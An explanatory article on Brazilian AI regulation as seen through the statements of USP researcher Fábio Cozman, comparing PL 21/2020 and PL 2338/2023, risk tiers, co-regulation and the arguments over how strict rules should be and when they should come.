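# Fábio Cozman on Brazil's AI bill and the regulation of artificial intelligence

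## Fábio Cozman, his research centre and Brazil's AI bills

Fábio Gagliardi Cozman is an artificial intelligence (AI) researcher and a full professor at the Escola Politécnica, the engineering school of the University of São Paulo (USP). He directs the university's Center for Artificial Intelligence (C4AI), which opened in 2020. Brazil's Congress has spent much of the time since then working on a general AI law, and Cozman commented on it in articles and interviews from 2022 onward. He generally preferred rules fitted to each sector over one law for everything, and he worried that strict rules would hold back AI development in Brazil. His statements are few and mostly short, and he co-wrote some of them.

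Cozman's career has been mostly technical. *Fabio Cozman's Home Page* lists an engineering degree from the Escola Politécnica and a doctorate from Carnegie Mellon University in the United States, where he worked on a lunar rover project before returning to USP to teach. His main subject is probabilistic reasoning, the study of how computers can draw conclusions from uncertain or incomplete information. Bayesian networks, a common tool in the field, are diagrams that link variables (a disease and its symptoms, say) by how probable each is given the others. He has also worked on credal sets, which are sets of probabilities used when the evidence is not enough to determine a single number. More recently he has turned to machine learning, in which programs learn patterns from data, and to the interpretability and social impact of AI systems.

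That background helps to explain why people asked him about the law, though it includes no legal training. He has chaired the AI committee of the Brazilian Computer Society, which also gave him its prize for scientific merit in AI, and he runs a centre that studies AI policy among other things. He wrote about models of regulation in *Regulação da inteligência artificial* (2022) with Cristina Godoy Bernardo de Oliveira, who teaches law at USP, and João Paulo Cândia Veiga, a political scientist there.

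Cozman now directs a second centre, the Center for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning (CIAAM), which USP founded in November 2023. CIAAM describes itself as a research centre linked directly to the Rector's Office. Its *Our Team* lists Cozman as director and both of his 2022 co-authors as members of the steering committee.

### What C4AI does and who pays for it

C4AI began work in October 2020 with backing from USP itself, IBM and FAPESP, the public agency that funds research in the state of São Paulo. Alisson (2020) reports in *Center for Artificial Intelligence supported by FAPESP, IBM and USP starts operating* that FAPESP and IBM each promised R$2 million a year for five years, and that USP promised R$4 million a year for laboratories, teaching staff and other costs. IBM's share is therefore a quarter of the yearly budget, and public money covers the rest. An IBM researcher,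 Cláudio Pinhanez, became deputy director, and C4AI became the first South American member of IBM's international network of university AI centres.

IBM develops AI systems, so a Brazilian AI law would apply to it. Readers may therefore weigh its funding of C4AI when considering the views of Cozman, the centre's director. Cozman disclosed that IBM and FAPESP fund the centre when he introduced it in an interview in Calvi's *Innovations et défis de l'intelligence artificielle au Brésil* (2024).

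The centre does both basic and applied research. Its opening programme covered crop and food security, the ocean off Brazil's coast, stroke care, software for Brazilian Portuguese, and the effects of AI on jobs and public policy. FAPESP's *Center for Artificial Intelligence (C4AI)* lists somewhat different topics, adding Indigenous languages and including "assessments of the state of artificial intelligence and its impact on society". It dates the grant from August 2020 to July 2025 and mentions no renewal. CIAAM's *AI at USP*, an undated list, still includes C4AI among the university's current projects.

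One C4AI study shows the kind of harm the AI bills were meant to address. Oliveira, who usually goes by Cristina Godoy, examined 2,300 lawsuits in the São Paulo state court over bank loans that customers had supposedly approved by facial recognition in a banking app. According to *Para filtrar as faces da IA*, a September 2023 article in the funding agency's magazine, Pesquisa FAPESP, 90% of the people suing did not recognise the loans. The court generally sided with the banks because it considered a face scan a safe substitute for a signature. Godoy disagreed, because the error rate is still high and customers cannot find out how the systems work.

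### How a bill becomes law, and the first AI bill

A Brazilian bill has the label PL (*projeto de lei*), followed by a number and a year. It must pass both houses of Congress, the Chamber of Deputies and the Senate. It starts in one house, and the other reviews it. If the reviewing house rejects the bill, Congress shelves it. If the reviewing house passes it unchanged, it goes to the president, who can sign or veto it. If the reviewing house amends it, the bill returns to the first house, which decides on the changes. This last route is likely for a long and contested bill. In a Senate committee transcript, one speaker said that the Chamber would certainly amend an AI text of such complexity and send it back.

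The deputy Eduardo Bismarck introduced PL 21/2020 in the Chamber in February 2020. By July 2022 the Chamber had passed it and the Senate was reviewing it. Oliveira and colleagues counted five AI bills at that point and judged this one the most likely to become law.

The bill was short, and the opening articles of its original version mostly list values and aims. Under Article 3, anyone interpreting the law must consider AI's importance to innovation, competitiveness and growth. Article 4 lists the foundations for using AI in Brazil, including innovation, free enterprise, human rights, non-discrimination and privacy. Article 5 sets goals such as higher productivity, better public services and less inequality.

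Critics found this too generic. Data Privacy Brasil, an organisation that runs a school and a non-profit research association on data protection, and whose funders include the Ford Foundation and the Open Society Foundations, sent Congress a technical note on the bill in 2021. Its main complaint was that the text had many principles and little binding force. A company can honour a principle such as "AI should not discriminate" more or less, whereas an inspector can check whether it obeyed a rule such as "Test the system for bias before you sell it, and keep the results". Data Privacy Brasil asked for a mixture of principles and strict commands backed by penalties, because it accepted that the latter had also proved insufficient on their own. It also thought that the bill leaned too far towards economic aims, and it denied that protecting fundamental rights is a barrier to innovation, a question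 central to much of the later debate.

### The commission of jurists

In March 2022 the Senate set up a commission of specialists in digital and civil law to study the bills before it and prepare a replacement text. The commission held seminars and public hearings for nine months, then delivered a 900-page report. About 20 of those pages became the basis of a new bill, PL 2338/2023. The commission's members included Bruno Bioni, the founder of Data Privacy Brasil and a leading critic of PL 21/2020, which the new bill displaced.

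Senator Rodrigo Pacheco, then president of the Senate, filed the bill on 3 May 2023, according to the Senate's running record, *Projeto de Lei n° 2338, de 2023*. On 16 August the Senate joined it with PL 21/2020 and several other AI bills so that one temporary committee could examine them together. Because the new bill started in the Senate, the Chamber would now be the reviewing house, a role the Senate had for PL 21/2020.

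### PL 2338/2023 as introduced

The new bill, *Projeto de Lei N° 2338, de 2023* (Pacheco, 2023), was much longer and more specific. It begins with rights for anyone affected by an AI system. People would have the right to know in advance that they were dealing with such a system and to ask for an explanation of its decision, which the company would have to provide within 15 days, or 30 in complex cases. If the decision had legal effects or significantly affected their interests, they could contest it and ask for a human review.

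Under risk-based regulation, the duties on companies and public bodies get stricter as the harm that a use of AI could do increases. The same face-recognition software might be lightly regulated when it sorts holiday photographs and heavily regulated when it helps the police identify a suspect. Bioni defended this approach, arguing that no "silver bullet" could impose the same governance on every sector. Cozman and his co-authors had started from much the same observation a year earlier but drew a different conclusion.

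The model for the Brazilian bill was the European Union's AI Act, which was still a proposal in 2023 and became law in 2024. The proposal had four levels of risk, according to Pesquisa FAPESP, while the Brazilian bill named only two.

| EU proposal (2023) | Example uses | PL 2338/2023 as introduced | Example uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable risk: a ban | Scoring citizens by their behaviour; predictive policing | Excessive risk: a ban | Unfair social scoring by public bodies; exploiting the vulnerabilities of children or disabled people to their harm |
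| High risk: checks before and after sale | Self-driving cars | High risk: use under added duties | Credit scoring; medical diagnosis |
| Limited risk: transparency duties | Software that makes synthetic images | No named category | |
| Minimal risk: no new duties | Spam filters | No named category | |

The two empty cells are a little misleading, because the Brazilian text also placed duties on suppliers of the remaining systems. Every supplier had to assess its system's risk before putting it on the market and keep a record of the assessment, even if it found the risk to be low. If one of these remaining systems caused damage, the law would presume that the company was at fault unless it could show otherwise. So the maker of a spam filter would have had new duties under the Brazilian proposal but none under the European one. For anyone worried about small companies, that may matter more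 than the number of categories.

The Brazilian bill was more permissive than the European scheme on the use of AI in criminal justice. Pesquisa FAPESP cites COMPAS as an example of a use the European scheme deems unacceptable. The program predicts whether defendants in the United States will reoffend, and it flags more Black people than white people as likely criminals. PL 2338/2023 would have classed such a program as high-risk, and therefore legal but subject to added duties. The bill did restrict live face recognition by the police in public places. They would need a specific federal law and a judge's authorisation, and could use it only for purposes such as finding missing people or pursuing crimes with a maximum sentence above two years. There was reason for caution, because researchers at the Federal University of Rio Grande do Norte had found that 90% of 151 people detained by the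 police in 2019 on the basis of face-recognition cameras were Black.

Article 17 lists 14 high-risk purposes. Godoy's bank loans are a useful test of what the label would mean in practice, since the list includes both biometric identification and the assessment of a person's creditworthiness. A bank that approved loans by face scan would very probably have to do the following:

- document how the system works, log its operation automatically and test its accuracy and reliability
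- manage its data so as to reduce discriminatory bias, and have people supervise the system who can overrule it or switch it off
- commission an algorithmic impact assessment, a study of the likely harms and the steps taken against them, from experts with functional independence, then share it with the supervisory authority and publish the conclusions

Suppliers and operators of high-risk systems would also be liable to customers for damage, whether or not they were at fault, each in proportion to its part in the harm. A company that broke the law could be fined up to 2% of its group's revenue in Brazil, capped at R$50 million per infraction, and the authority could also suspend the system.

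The bill let the federal government choose that supervisory authority, which would have the power to issue detailed rules, update the risk lists and impose penalties, in coordination with each sector's existing regulators. It also provided for regulatory sandboxes, where companies, particularly start-ups, could try out products under supervision and with relaxed rules.

Both bills are examples of formal regulation, in which a legislature passes binding rules backed by penalties, though PL 21/2020 had few binding rules. Under regulated self-regulation, by contrast, the companies in a sector agree on, monitor and apply their own rules. Under co-regulation, the state and private companies make and enforce the rules together. PL 2338/2023 borrowed a little from both alternatives, since it let companies and their associations write codes of good practice, which the authority could then approve.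 In October 2023 the Senate committee held a hearing on these models and on whether regulation should be sectoral or unified.

People also disagreed about when to regulate AI. Preemptive regulation, which sets rules for a technology before people understand its uses and harms well, risks addressing the wrong things. PL 2338/2023 soon faced a version of this problem. The jurists did most of their work before the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, and the bill that followed had no provisions on general-purpose generative AI, which writes text or makes images on request. One paragraph required suppliers of general-purpose systems to include the intended uses in their risk assessments, but this did little to address what soon became the most widely discussed form of AI. Pesquisa FAPESP expected the text to change for this reason.

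The Senate passed an amended version in December 2024, and the bill was still before the Chamber in July 2026. That month, Congress put off the vote until after that year's elections, according to Startupi's *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal* (2026).

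## 2022: the argument that no single law can cover all AI

In July 2022, PL 21/2020 looked like the AI bill that Congress would pass. That month, Cristina Godoy Bernardo de Oliveira, João Paulo Cândia Veiga and Fábio Cozman argued in *Computação Brasil*, the magazine of the Brazilian Computer Society, that a general AI law was close to impossible. Their four-page article does not distinguish Cozman's views from those of his co-authors.

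Oliveira and colleagues define regulation broadly, as control over the behaviour of entities, so it includes codes that companies write for themselves as well as laws. They begin with the advantages of formal regulation. The state can order a company to do something and punish it if it refuses, which they consider an efficient way to get companies to comply. Clear rules also make it less likely that courts in different places, or at different levels, will decide similar cases in opposite ways.

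Against these benefits they set three costs:

- Laws are burdensome and inflexible, which could harm innovation in Brazil.
- Laws take a long time to pass, and Congress can't amend them as fast as the technology changes.
- AI has so many uses in so many sectors that one law would struggle to deal with the particulars of each.

They conclude that it is "almost impossible" to establish a general legal framework for AI. They write that a self-sufficient legal system for the whole field is not feasible, so Brazil needs specific laws for each sector and each application.

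Not all of these objections support this conclusion. If laws are burdensome and slow, a law on AI in aviation would be too, yet the article supports such a law. Only the breadth of AI counts against a general law in particular, and it mainly counts against one that tries to be self-sufficient. The article does not discuss a general law that leaves the details to other bodies.

The authors were right that legislation is slow. More than three years after PL 2338/2023 was introduced, the Chamber was still discussing it, with 37 other proposals attached, according to Senado Notícias' *Descartada em encontro de EUA e China, regulação da IA é analisada* (2026). But narrower bills go through the same Congress. Two that were also pending would cover the use of AI to monitor people who attack women and the government's own use of AI. A country that regulated AI only through narrow laws would need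 many of them and would have to keep amending them all.

### Three models for different sectors

The authors reserve formal law for sensitive fields that affect national security, such as military uses of AI and civil aviation, where they call legal regulation "fundamental". So they accept some binding rules but object to the scope of a general law.

They thought regulated self-regulation suits well-structured sectors in which companies fear a scandal, such as banking. Under open banking, customers can have one bank share their data with another. If a bank's AI infers from a customer's account history that the customer will probably miss a payment, does that inference go to the new bank or stay with the bank that produced it? They expected the banks to settle this among themselves.

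They also point to payroll loans, which are repaid directly from the borrower's wages or pension. Two banking associations, ABBC and Febraban, had proposed a self-regulation scheme for these loans, and many institutions joined. The authors present it as a case of self-regulation working well. But they give no figures on complaints or penalties, and high membership alone doesn't show that the scheme protects borrowers.

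Oliveira's later study of lawsuits over loans approved by face scan makes banking look like a less safe choice. People who sue are not typical customers, so the lawsuits don't show how often banks make mistakes, and the loans may not have been payroll loans. But fear of scandal can't restrain a bank much if, as Oliveira complained, outsiders can't see how its system works.

The paper recommends co-regulation for sectors that change constantly and depend on investment. Companies in these sectors are often unstable and have heavy expenses, which makes it hard for them to police themselves, so the state needs to take part. The two examples are robotics and artificial neural networks, programs that learn from data by adjusting a large number of internal connections. The paper calls for public oversight of neural networks because it is often hard to explain why they produced a particular answer.

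As an example of co-regulation, they cite Brazil's general data protection law, the LGPD, and the ANPD, the authority that oversees it. This example is awkward for their case because the LGPD is a general law that applies to banks, hospitals and shops. If it is a good model for regulating AI, then regulating many sectors with one law isn't hopeless.

### One loan decision under four sets of rules

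Neural networks are also a technique, and banking is a sector, so a bank that uses a neural network falls under two of the article's recommendations. Suppose, in an example that isn't from the article, that a bank trains a neural network on its past loans and uses it to decide new applications. The bank turns down a woman with a steady job and no debts, and its staff can't tell her why.

| Rules | Who writes them | Who checks the bank | What the customer can do |
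|---|---|---|---|
| Regulated self-regulation | The banks, through their associations | The banks and their associations | Complain through whatever channel the banks' code provides |
| Co-regulation | A regulator sets the aims, such as explaining refusals, and the banks work out how to meet them | The bank tests its system and the regulator inspects the results | Complain to the bank, then to the regulator |
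| A formal law on AI in lending | Congress | A regulator and the courts | Rely on whatever rights Congress has written into the law |
| PL 2338/2023, as introduced | Congress, with further rules from a central authority | The central authority, in coordination with the Central Bank | Demand an explanation, contest the refusal and ask for a human review |

She would have some protection even without new rules. Article 20 of the LGPD already gives people a right to have fully automated decisions reviewed, as Oliveira (2022) points out in *Desafios da regulação do digital e da inteligência artificial no Brasil*. The ANPD can also audit a company that refuses to explain how it made such a decision.

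The July article has no rule for choosing between the first two rows, but its reasoning seems to favour co-regulation. The case for letting banks regulate themselves depends on their reputation, and reputation works only if people can tell how a bank behaved, which a neural network makes difficult.

The 2023 text of PL 2338/2023 classed any system that assessed a person's creditworthiness as high-risk, whatever technique the bank used. The customer could ask, free of charge, for the main factors behind the refusal, the data the bank used and its source. She could correct mistakes in the data, and she could contest the result if the method was statistically unreliable or did not properly consider her individual characteristics. If the bank proved that human review was impossible, it would have to offer another effective way to reconsider her case.

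The bank would have the duties described in the previous section, such as testing and an impact assessment. It would also have to take technical measures to make its results explainable. This might be the hardest duty to meet with a neural network, so some banks might switch to a simpler model.

The bill still left room for the other approaches. The authority would consider a bank's voluntary adherence to a code of practice when deciding on penalties. It would also have to consult the relevant sector regulator before adding new uses to the high-risk list. ITS Rio, a technology policy institute, noted that a later draft treated compliance with a sector's own legislation as equivalent to meeting the bill's governance duties. That would matter a good deal to banks, which already have many rules to follow.

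### Bioni's risk levels

Bruno Bioni, one of the Senate's jurists, agrees with Oliveira, Veiga and Cozman that the same governance can't suit every sector, but he disputes their assumption that a general law would have to govern them all the same way. In 2023 he told Pesquisa FAPESP that the answer was to classify AI systems by risk, which would let one law treat them differently.

He also had a reason to want common rules. Programs that learn from past data can reproduce or amplify discrimination, in hiring as easily as in lending. If the same problem occurs in many sectors, it makes sense to address part of it with rules that cover them all.

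Risk levels answer only part of the objection. They determine how much scrutiny a system gets, but a credit model and a program that diagnoses tumours can both be high-risk and need quite different tests. The 2023 bill partly allowed for this by requiring reliability tests suited to the sector and type of application, but someone who knows the sector would still have to decide what those tests should be.

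By the end of 2022 Oliveira, one of the three authors, had publicly taken a position close to Bioni's. In an article she wrote alone for *Revista USP*, she said it was important for Brazil to have a general AI framework, provided that it contained definitions, a taxonomy and a risk classification. Congress could then pass sector laws consistent with it. She criticized PL 21/2020 for having none of these elements. She warned that judges would have to fill the gaps and would decide differently in different regions. The case law could take decades to settle, and the uncertainty would drive investment away.

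Her example was liability, the question of who pays when an AI system causes harm. PL 21/2020 generally required victims to prove that the company was at fault, except in consumer cases. One group of jurists objected that victims would find this too difficult. Another group defended the rule, arguing that most AI systems pose low or medium risks and that start-ups could not afford to pay for harm that was not their fault. Oliveira thought the two sides disagreed because the bill did not classify systems by risk. With risk classes, Congress could apply different liability rules to dangerous and harmless systems.

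Oliveira still wanted sector rules, so she had not abandoned the July argument. But her call for a general framework is hard to reconcile with the claim that such a framework is almost impossible. She also thought it premature to pass one before people understood AI better, which may explain part of the difference. It is unclear whether Cozman agreed with her.

Veiga had also tried to improve the general bill. In June 2022, a month before the joint article, Veiga and Marcilio (2022) sent the commission of jurists a letter, *Carta de Sugestões*, proposing amendments to PL 21/2020. They wanted to ban social scoring by public and private bodies, and to require companies to take out liability insurance for high-risk work under government contracts. Under the bill's text, which they reproduced beside their comments, public bodies were already supposed to act sector by sector and in proportion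 to risk. So PL 21/2020 was not really the self-sufficient law that the July article ruled out. Its weakness was more that it left so much for others to decide.

### Almeida's co-regulation

Virgílio Almeida, a computer scientist at the Federal University of Minas Gerais, shares the three authors' doubt that legislation can keep up. He told Pesquisa FAPESP that it is difficult to deal with all the changes in AI through one law because they happen so quickly. He favours co-regulation, which he had proposed in *On the Development of AI Governance Frameworks* (Almeida, Mendes and Doneda, 2023). The government would set guidelines and public policies, and companies would create and follow their own internal systems for meeting them.

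Almeida disagrees with Oliveira, Veiga and Cozman about whether each sector needs a different model. They recommend co-regulation for fields such as robotics and leave banks to regulate themselves, while Almeida proposes co-regulation for AI generally. Under his model, a bank and a hospital would each write their own rules within the government's guidelines, so those rules could still differ a great deal. How well this protected people would depend on what happened to a company that ignored its own rules. A guideline without penalties would have much the same weakness as PL 21/2020.

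Co-regulation is also compatible with a general law. One of Almeida's co-authors, Laura Schertel Mendes, was the rapporteur of the commission of jurists whose draft became PL 2338/2023. Bioni, Mendes and Almeida (2025), in *Brasil não deve copiar Europa ou Texas para regular IA*, defended the Senate's amended version of that bill, praising it for relying on co-regulation and on existing sector agencies, with the ANPD as coordinator. They wrote that an AI system that controls irrigation on a farm would not need an impact assessment, while one that decides who gets social assistance would face stricter requirements. Bioni and Mendes were not neutral judges of the bill, because they had helped to draft the original text.

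### Can a general law leave the details to sector regulators?

A law of this kind avoids most of the 2022 objection because it does not try to foresee every use of AI, and because a sector regulator can usually change a technical rule faster than Congress can amend a statute. It also covers uses that a purely sectoral system might miss. For example, employers in every industry can use software to screen job applicants, so it is not obvious which sector's regulator would be responsible. Data Privacy Brasil's *Opinião legal sobre a coordenação regulatória no PL 2.338* (2025), a legal opinion it commissioned with Bioni, interprets the bill in this way, with the coordinating authority mainly issuing general norms and regulating fully only where no sector authority exists.

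Part of the objection still applies, because a general law must define AI. The 2023 text covered systems that use machine learning or logic to infer how to reach a set of goals and that produce predictions, recommendations or decisions. That definition includes a vast range of software, and the bill required suppliers to assess the risk of all of it. Leaving the details to sector regulators would not remove this burden.

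Another question is who decides when the regulators disagree. Oliveira thought it risky to concentrate the work in one body, which would struggle to gather expertise in everything from health to education. Dora Kaufman, who studies the ethical and social effects of AI at the Pontifical Catholic University of São Paulo, suggested in 2023 that the Central Bank could oversee AI in banking and the health regulator, Anvisa, in medicine. The Senate's amendments to the bill did not satisfy her. In slides for a committee of the Câmara dos Deputados in September 2025, she argued that the ANPD's expertise is in personal data, which most AI applications do not involve. She wanted the sector agencies to be sovereign in their own fields and to elect a coordinator from among themselves every two years.

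## 2023: warnings against early and restrictive rules

In 2022 Cozman, Oliveira and Veiga objected mainly to the breadth of a general AI law. By late 2023 ChatGPT had brought AI into everyday conversation and PL 2338/2023 was before the Senate. Cozman's comments that year were more about how strict the rules should be and how soon Congress should make them.

Cozman had also urged caution on 8 July 2021, when he testified at a Chamber of Deputies hearing on PL 21/2020, which the deputies had put on a fast track to a vote. According to ABES, a trade association of Brazilian software companies, he told them to avoid "excessive ties that could delay our progress". He said that the European Union expected to discuss its own proposal for another two or three years, which turned out to be about right, and that some of the terms were hard even to define. Rafael Sebben of Fenainfo, a federation of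 IT companies, went further and opposed any new regulation because he thought data protection and consumer laws already covered many of the same points. Gustavo Rodrigues of Iris, an internet and society research institute, wanted more debate on rights and obligations because he saw an "abyss" between companies' ethical promises and the discriminatory ways people actually used AI. No testimony by Cozman has been found in the congressional hearing records from 2022 to 2024.

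### From strict rules to imported technology

In September 2023 Cozman told Pesquisa FAPESP that very restrictive regulation could prevent innovation from developing locally, and that Brazil would end up having to import the technology. *The challenges of regulating artificial intelligence* (2024), the magazine's English translation, uses "hamper" for the Portuguese *impedir* ("to prevent"), which weakens the original claim. The published remark is a single sentence and does not specify which rules he would consider very restrictive or whether PL 2338/2023 contained any.

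He also left out most of the steps by which strict rules would lead to imports. Fernando Filgueiras, a political scientist at the Federal University of Goiás, described one of them in the same article.

| Step in the argument | Who stated it |
|---|---|
| Strict rules make it more expensive to develop and sell AI | Neither, though Filgueiras mentioned the burden of sanctions |
| Large foreign companies can bear this better than small Brazilian ones | Filgueiras |
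| Less AI innovation takes place in Brazil | Cozman |
| Brazilian customers still want the products, and foreign suppliers may legally sell them | Neither |
| Brazil imports the technology | Cozman |

The second step depends on how much of the cost is fixed. Suppose, using invented figures, that testing, documentation and an impact assessment cost R$500,000 for a credit-scoring system, whoever sells it. A start-up with annual sales of R$2 million would have to spend a quarter of its revenue on compliance. A multinational with annual Brazilian sales of R$200 million would spend 0.25%. The start-up might well give up, and a bank that would have bought its system would buy the multinational's instead.

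Fines support the argument less than paperwork does. The maximum fine in PL 2338/2023 rose with revenue, so a small company would risk a smaller fine. Only the R$50 million cap favoured the largest groups, those with revenue above R$2.5 billion a year in Brazil. The power to suspend a system is probably a bigger worry for a start-up, which may have only one product.

The fourth step doesn't work for bans, because public bodies forbidden to score citizens unfairly can't avoid the ban by buying the software abroad. It works better for the duties on high-risk systems, particularly since the Brazilian bill followed the European model. A foreign company that already met the European requirements would have done some of the work of complying in Brazil, whereas a Brazilian company that sold only at home would have done none.

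Brazil was already importing much of its AI without an AI law. The evidence comes from *Recomendações para o avanço da inteligência artificial no Brasil* (2023), a Brazilian Academy of Sciences report that Cozman helped to draft. Most AI-related patents filed in Brazil come from technology developed in the United States. Brazil produced fewer than 400 doctorates in computing in 2016, compared with about 1,800 a year in the United States, and many of its specialists leave for better-paid work abroad. A lenient AI law would not fix any of these problems. Strict rules could still increase Brazil's dependence on imported AI, but Cozman did not estimate by how much.

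Filgueiras shared this worry but thought Congress should respond by linking the legislation to incentives for research and industry, so that small Brazilian companies would not fall behind. He suggested that the government's 2021 AI strategy could complement the new rules, but he had criticised it as generic and unclear about how the government would support research in universities and companies. The science ministry did not answer the magazine's questions about the strategy.

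Oliveira also wanted funding to accompany the rules. Unlike the Brazilian bill, the European proposal provided for an assessment of how regulation would affect small and medium-sized companies. She said such an assessment would let a government work out how much it needed to invest to support innovation. She also doubted that regulatory sandboxes would work well without a budget and a decision about which areas of AI to support.

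In the invented example, a grant of R$400,000 would cut the start-up's compliance cost from 25% of its sales to 5% without removing any protection for borrowers. Cozman's remark could mean that strict rules cost too much, and a grant would answer that objection. It could also mean that strict rules prevent a company from building something useful at all, or delay the company until a foreign competitor has taken the market, and a grant wouldn't help with those problems.

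The Academy also asked for public money, suggesting an agency with a budget of about R$1 billion a year for five years. Its most specific complaint about existing rules, which had little to do with AI, was that professors at public universities still lack the legal security to start companies based on their research, while their counterparts in North America can do so easily. If Brazil wants more AI start-ups, changing those rules may matter as much as anything in PL 2338/2023.

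### The case for waiting

Cozman and his 2022 co-authors returned to the question of timing in *This hot AI summer will impact Brazil's democracy*, a three-page comment published in *Nature Human Behaviour* on 20 November 2023 (de Oliveira, Cozman and Veiga, 2023). In the two-sentence abstract, they ask for balance in the debate about AI and fake news and "caution against preemptive AI regulation". The abstract gives no reasons for the warning, proposes no alternative, and doesn't mention PL 2338/2023 or the European AI Act.

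A Brazilian controversy that July shows why someone might worry about hasty rules on fake media. A car maker's advertisement used a deepfake, a realistic synthetic video, to show the singer Elis Regina, who died in 1982, performing with her daughter Maria Rita. Conar, the advertising industry's self-regulation council, opened a case about the use of Elis Regina's image, and members of Congress introduced at least two bills on AI-generated images and voices of dead people.

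Antonio Carlos Morato, a law professor at USP who studies copyright and AI, told Pesquisa FAPESP that Brazil did not need the bills because the Constitution, the Civil Code and the copyright law already protect a person's image and voice. He said relatives up to the fourth degree can defend those rights after the person's death. He considered the children's permission for the advertisement valid.

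Deepfakes are harder to deal with in elections than in advertising. A dead singer's family can decide whether to permit an advertisement, but a false recording of a candidate may influence voters before a court can act. Existing law could still prohibit the recording, though a remedy after the vote is of limited use. We therefore can't conclude from deepfakes in general whether Congress should wait.

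Some of AI's harms were already understood by 2023, so regulating it then was not entirely preemptive. Oliveira's research group had examined the face-recognition systems that 30 Brazilian cities used to detect fraud in fare discounts for students and elderly passengers. It rated transparency as very low in 60% of them. The cities did not disclose how they collected and processed passengers' data or what they counted as a sign of fraud. Her study of disputed bank loans pointed to a similar problem in lending. The Academy's report, which Cozman and 15 others drafted, also cites "concrete evidence" that AI can cause harm, including discrimination.

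The warning therefore applies more to general-purpose generative AI, whose uses were changing monthly, than to face recognition or credit scoring. Congress could have required banks to explain how they check faces and waited longer to write detailed rules for chatbots.

Oliveira herself had given a reason not to wait too long when she told Pesquisa FAPESP, two months before the comment appeared, that leaving the regulation of AI uncertain could harm citizens. Customers in the loan cases, for instance, struggled to challenge the bank when they couldn't find out which company had supplied the face-recognition system. Each year without clear rules harms people in that position, as a badly designed rule would harm a start-up.

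These two statements are compatible if she wanted clear rules but not hurried ones, as she had also argued in her 2022 article. But waiting is better only if the later law improves enough to make up for the harm in the meantime, and neither Oliveira's interview nor the abstract offers a way to estimate that. Congress could also remove some of the uncertainty quickly, for example by requiring banks to disclose their suppliers, while it debates the rest.

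Dora Kaufman, the AI ethics specialist, came closest to Cozman's position. She told the magazine that premature regulation can restrict innovation and still fail to protect society, and that the process matters as much as the final text. Her examples were the Marco Civil da Internet, Brazil's law on internet rights, and the European AI legislation. Brazil's Congress passed the Marco Civil in 2014 after open discussions that began in 2009. Kaufman dated the public consultation on the European legislation to April 2021.

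Both examples ended in a general law, so Kaufman's warning was about how to prepare one. PL 2338/2023 has come close to the five-year standard, since it was still before the Chamber more than four years after the jurists began work. But Kaufman wanted legislators to use that time to learn about AI and to involve more of society, and a bill can sit in committee without either happening.

### The Academy's conditions for a law

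The Academy's report gives a more developed view of regulation than any of Cozman's statements from 2023. Virgílio Almeida, the advocate of co-regulation, coordinated the group that wrote it. Cozman contributed to the report, but it does not identify which passages he wrote, so it may not reflect his view on every point.

The Academia Brasileira de Ciências accepts that Brazil needs principles, rules and laws to reduce the risks of AI, but wants them to protect society without delaying or paralysing the technology. It says lawmakers should carefully justify each restriction, explain why existing laws are not enough, and avoid unnecessary overlap with data protection and consumer law.

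The bill's right to contest an automated decision would probably pass this test. The LGPD, the data protection law, already gives people a right of review. But at a Senate hearing recorded in Senado Federal's *Notas Taquigráficas* (2023), Lucas Borges de Carvalho of the ANPD said the law left questions about human involvement in such reviews, which PL 2338/2023 treated in more detail. Senators could point to that gap to justify the new right.

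The bill's penalties might run into more trouble. Carvalho observed that they were very similar to those in the LGPD, and he wanted wording that would prevent conflicts between the two laws. If a bank misused personal data in a credit model, for example, it could be unclear whether one law's penalties would apply or both. Carvalho had an institutional interest in how this was resolved, because he was also arguing for the ANPD to have the central role in regulating AI.

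The Academy also worried that if lawmakers communicated badly, people might abandon work that nobody had proposed to ban. For instance, a hospital researcher might hear that medical diagnosis is "high-risk" and drop a project that the bill would have allowed under added duties. In its report, the Academy therefore asked for scientists to help explain any new rules to the public. It added that some fears about AI have more to do with science fiction than with practice.

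The Academy's report also called for a debate that was not confined to a specific commission and that included scientists of proven competence. This looks like a criticism of the commission of jurists, though the report doesn't name it. The Senate had already begun to hear from computer scientists. On 19 October, a month before Cozman's interview about the report, its AI committee's guests included Marcelo Finger and André Carlos Ponce de Leon Ferreira de Carvalho, both of USP. Carvalho had helped to draft the report.

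The report's conclusion is less careful than its section on regulation. It states the hope that no regulation will restrict the development of Brazilian science and technology. Taken literally, that would rule out almost any binding duty on developers, including duties that would meet the Academy's own test. The report's proposal for easy-to-use, legally secure sandboxes is more practical, because it would let companies test products without exempting the whole field from regulation.

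### Data, medicine and jobs

Cozman discussed the report with the university's radio station on 22 November 2023. In Jornal da USP's written account of the interview, *A sociedade precisa se preparar para usar a IA como uma revolução* (2023), he was fairly optimistic about Brazil's position. He put the country between 15th and 20th in the world for academic output in AI, but said it had slipped a few places and needed to invest more because other countries were doing so.

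He also explained that most countries use the same basic AI tools, and that each needs people who can adapt them to its own society and culture. He gave the example of language software, which may work very well but still not handle Brazilian accents or Indigenous dialects. This softens his earlier remark about imports, since a country can do valuable work at home on a foreign model. The loss he feared need not be that of a complete Brazilian alternative to ChatGPT.

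Strict rules could affect that kind of work too. For example, a small company might adapt a language model developed abroad to help Brazilian doctors diagnose patients. Under PL 2338/2023 as introduced, its product would be high-risk, and the company would have to document how the system worked. But it might know little about how the foreign developer had trained the model. Stricter rules for the developer could therefore make it easier for the Brazilian company to comply, for example by requiring the developer to share that information.

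Cozman named two dangers that he thought people did not yet understand well. AI tools might intrude on private data and make decisions without telling anyone, and they might give inaccurate medical analyses without a doctor's involvement. The article also lists excessive automation, which could affect many kinds of workers. He said the report had examined such problems, what other countries had decided about them and what Brazil could adopt. In the article, he does not propose a specific rule.

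He emphasised that society needs to educate people who don't know the technology and retrain those who need it. Education would help a doctor recognise an implausible result, but it would do less for a patient who uses an app alone and can't tell that the answer is wrong.

Fernando Malerbi of the Brazilian Diabetes Society had told senators at the October hearing that an app that misjudges a meal's nutritional content poses a different risk from a program that misses a potentially blinding eye disease. He wanted the rules to reflect this difference and developers to show that a system works on a population other than the one it was designed for. He also asked for an easier route to approval, depending on the risk, so that regulation would not discourage research. Like Cozman, he thought doctors and patients needed education, but he wanted it in addition to these checks.

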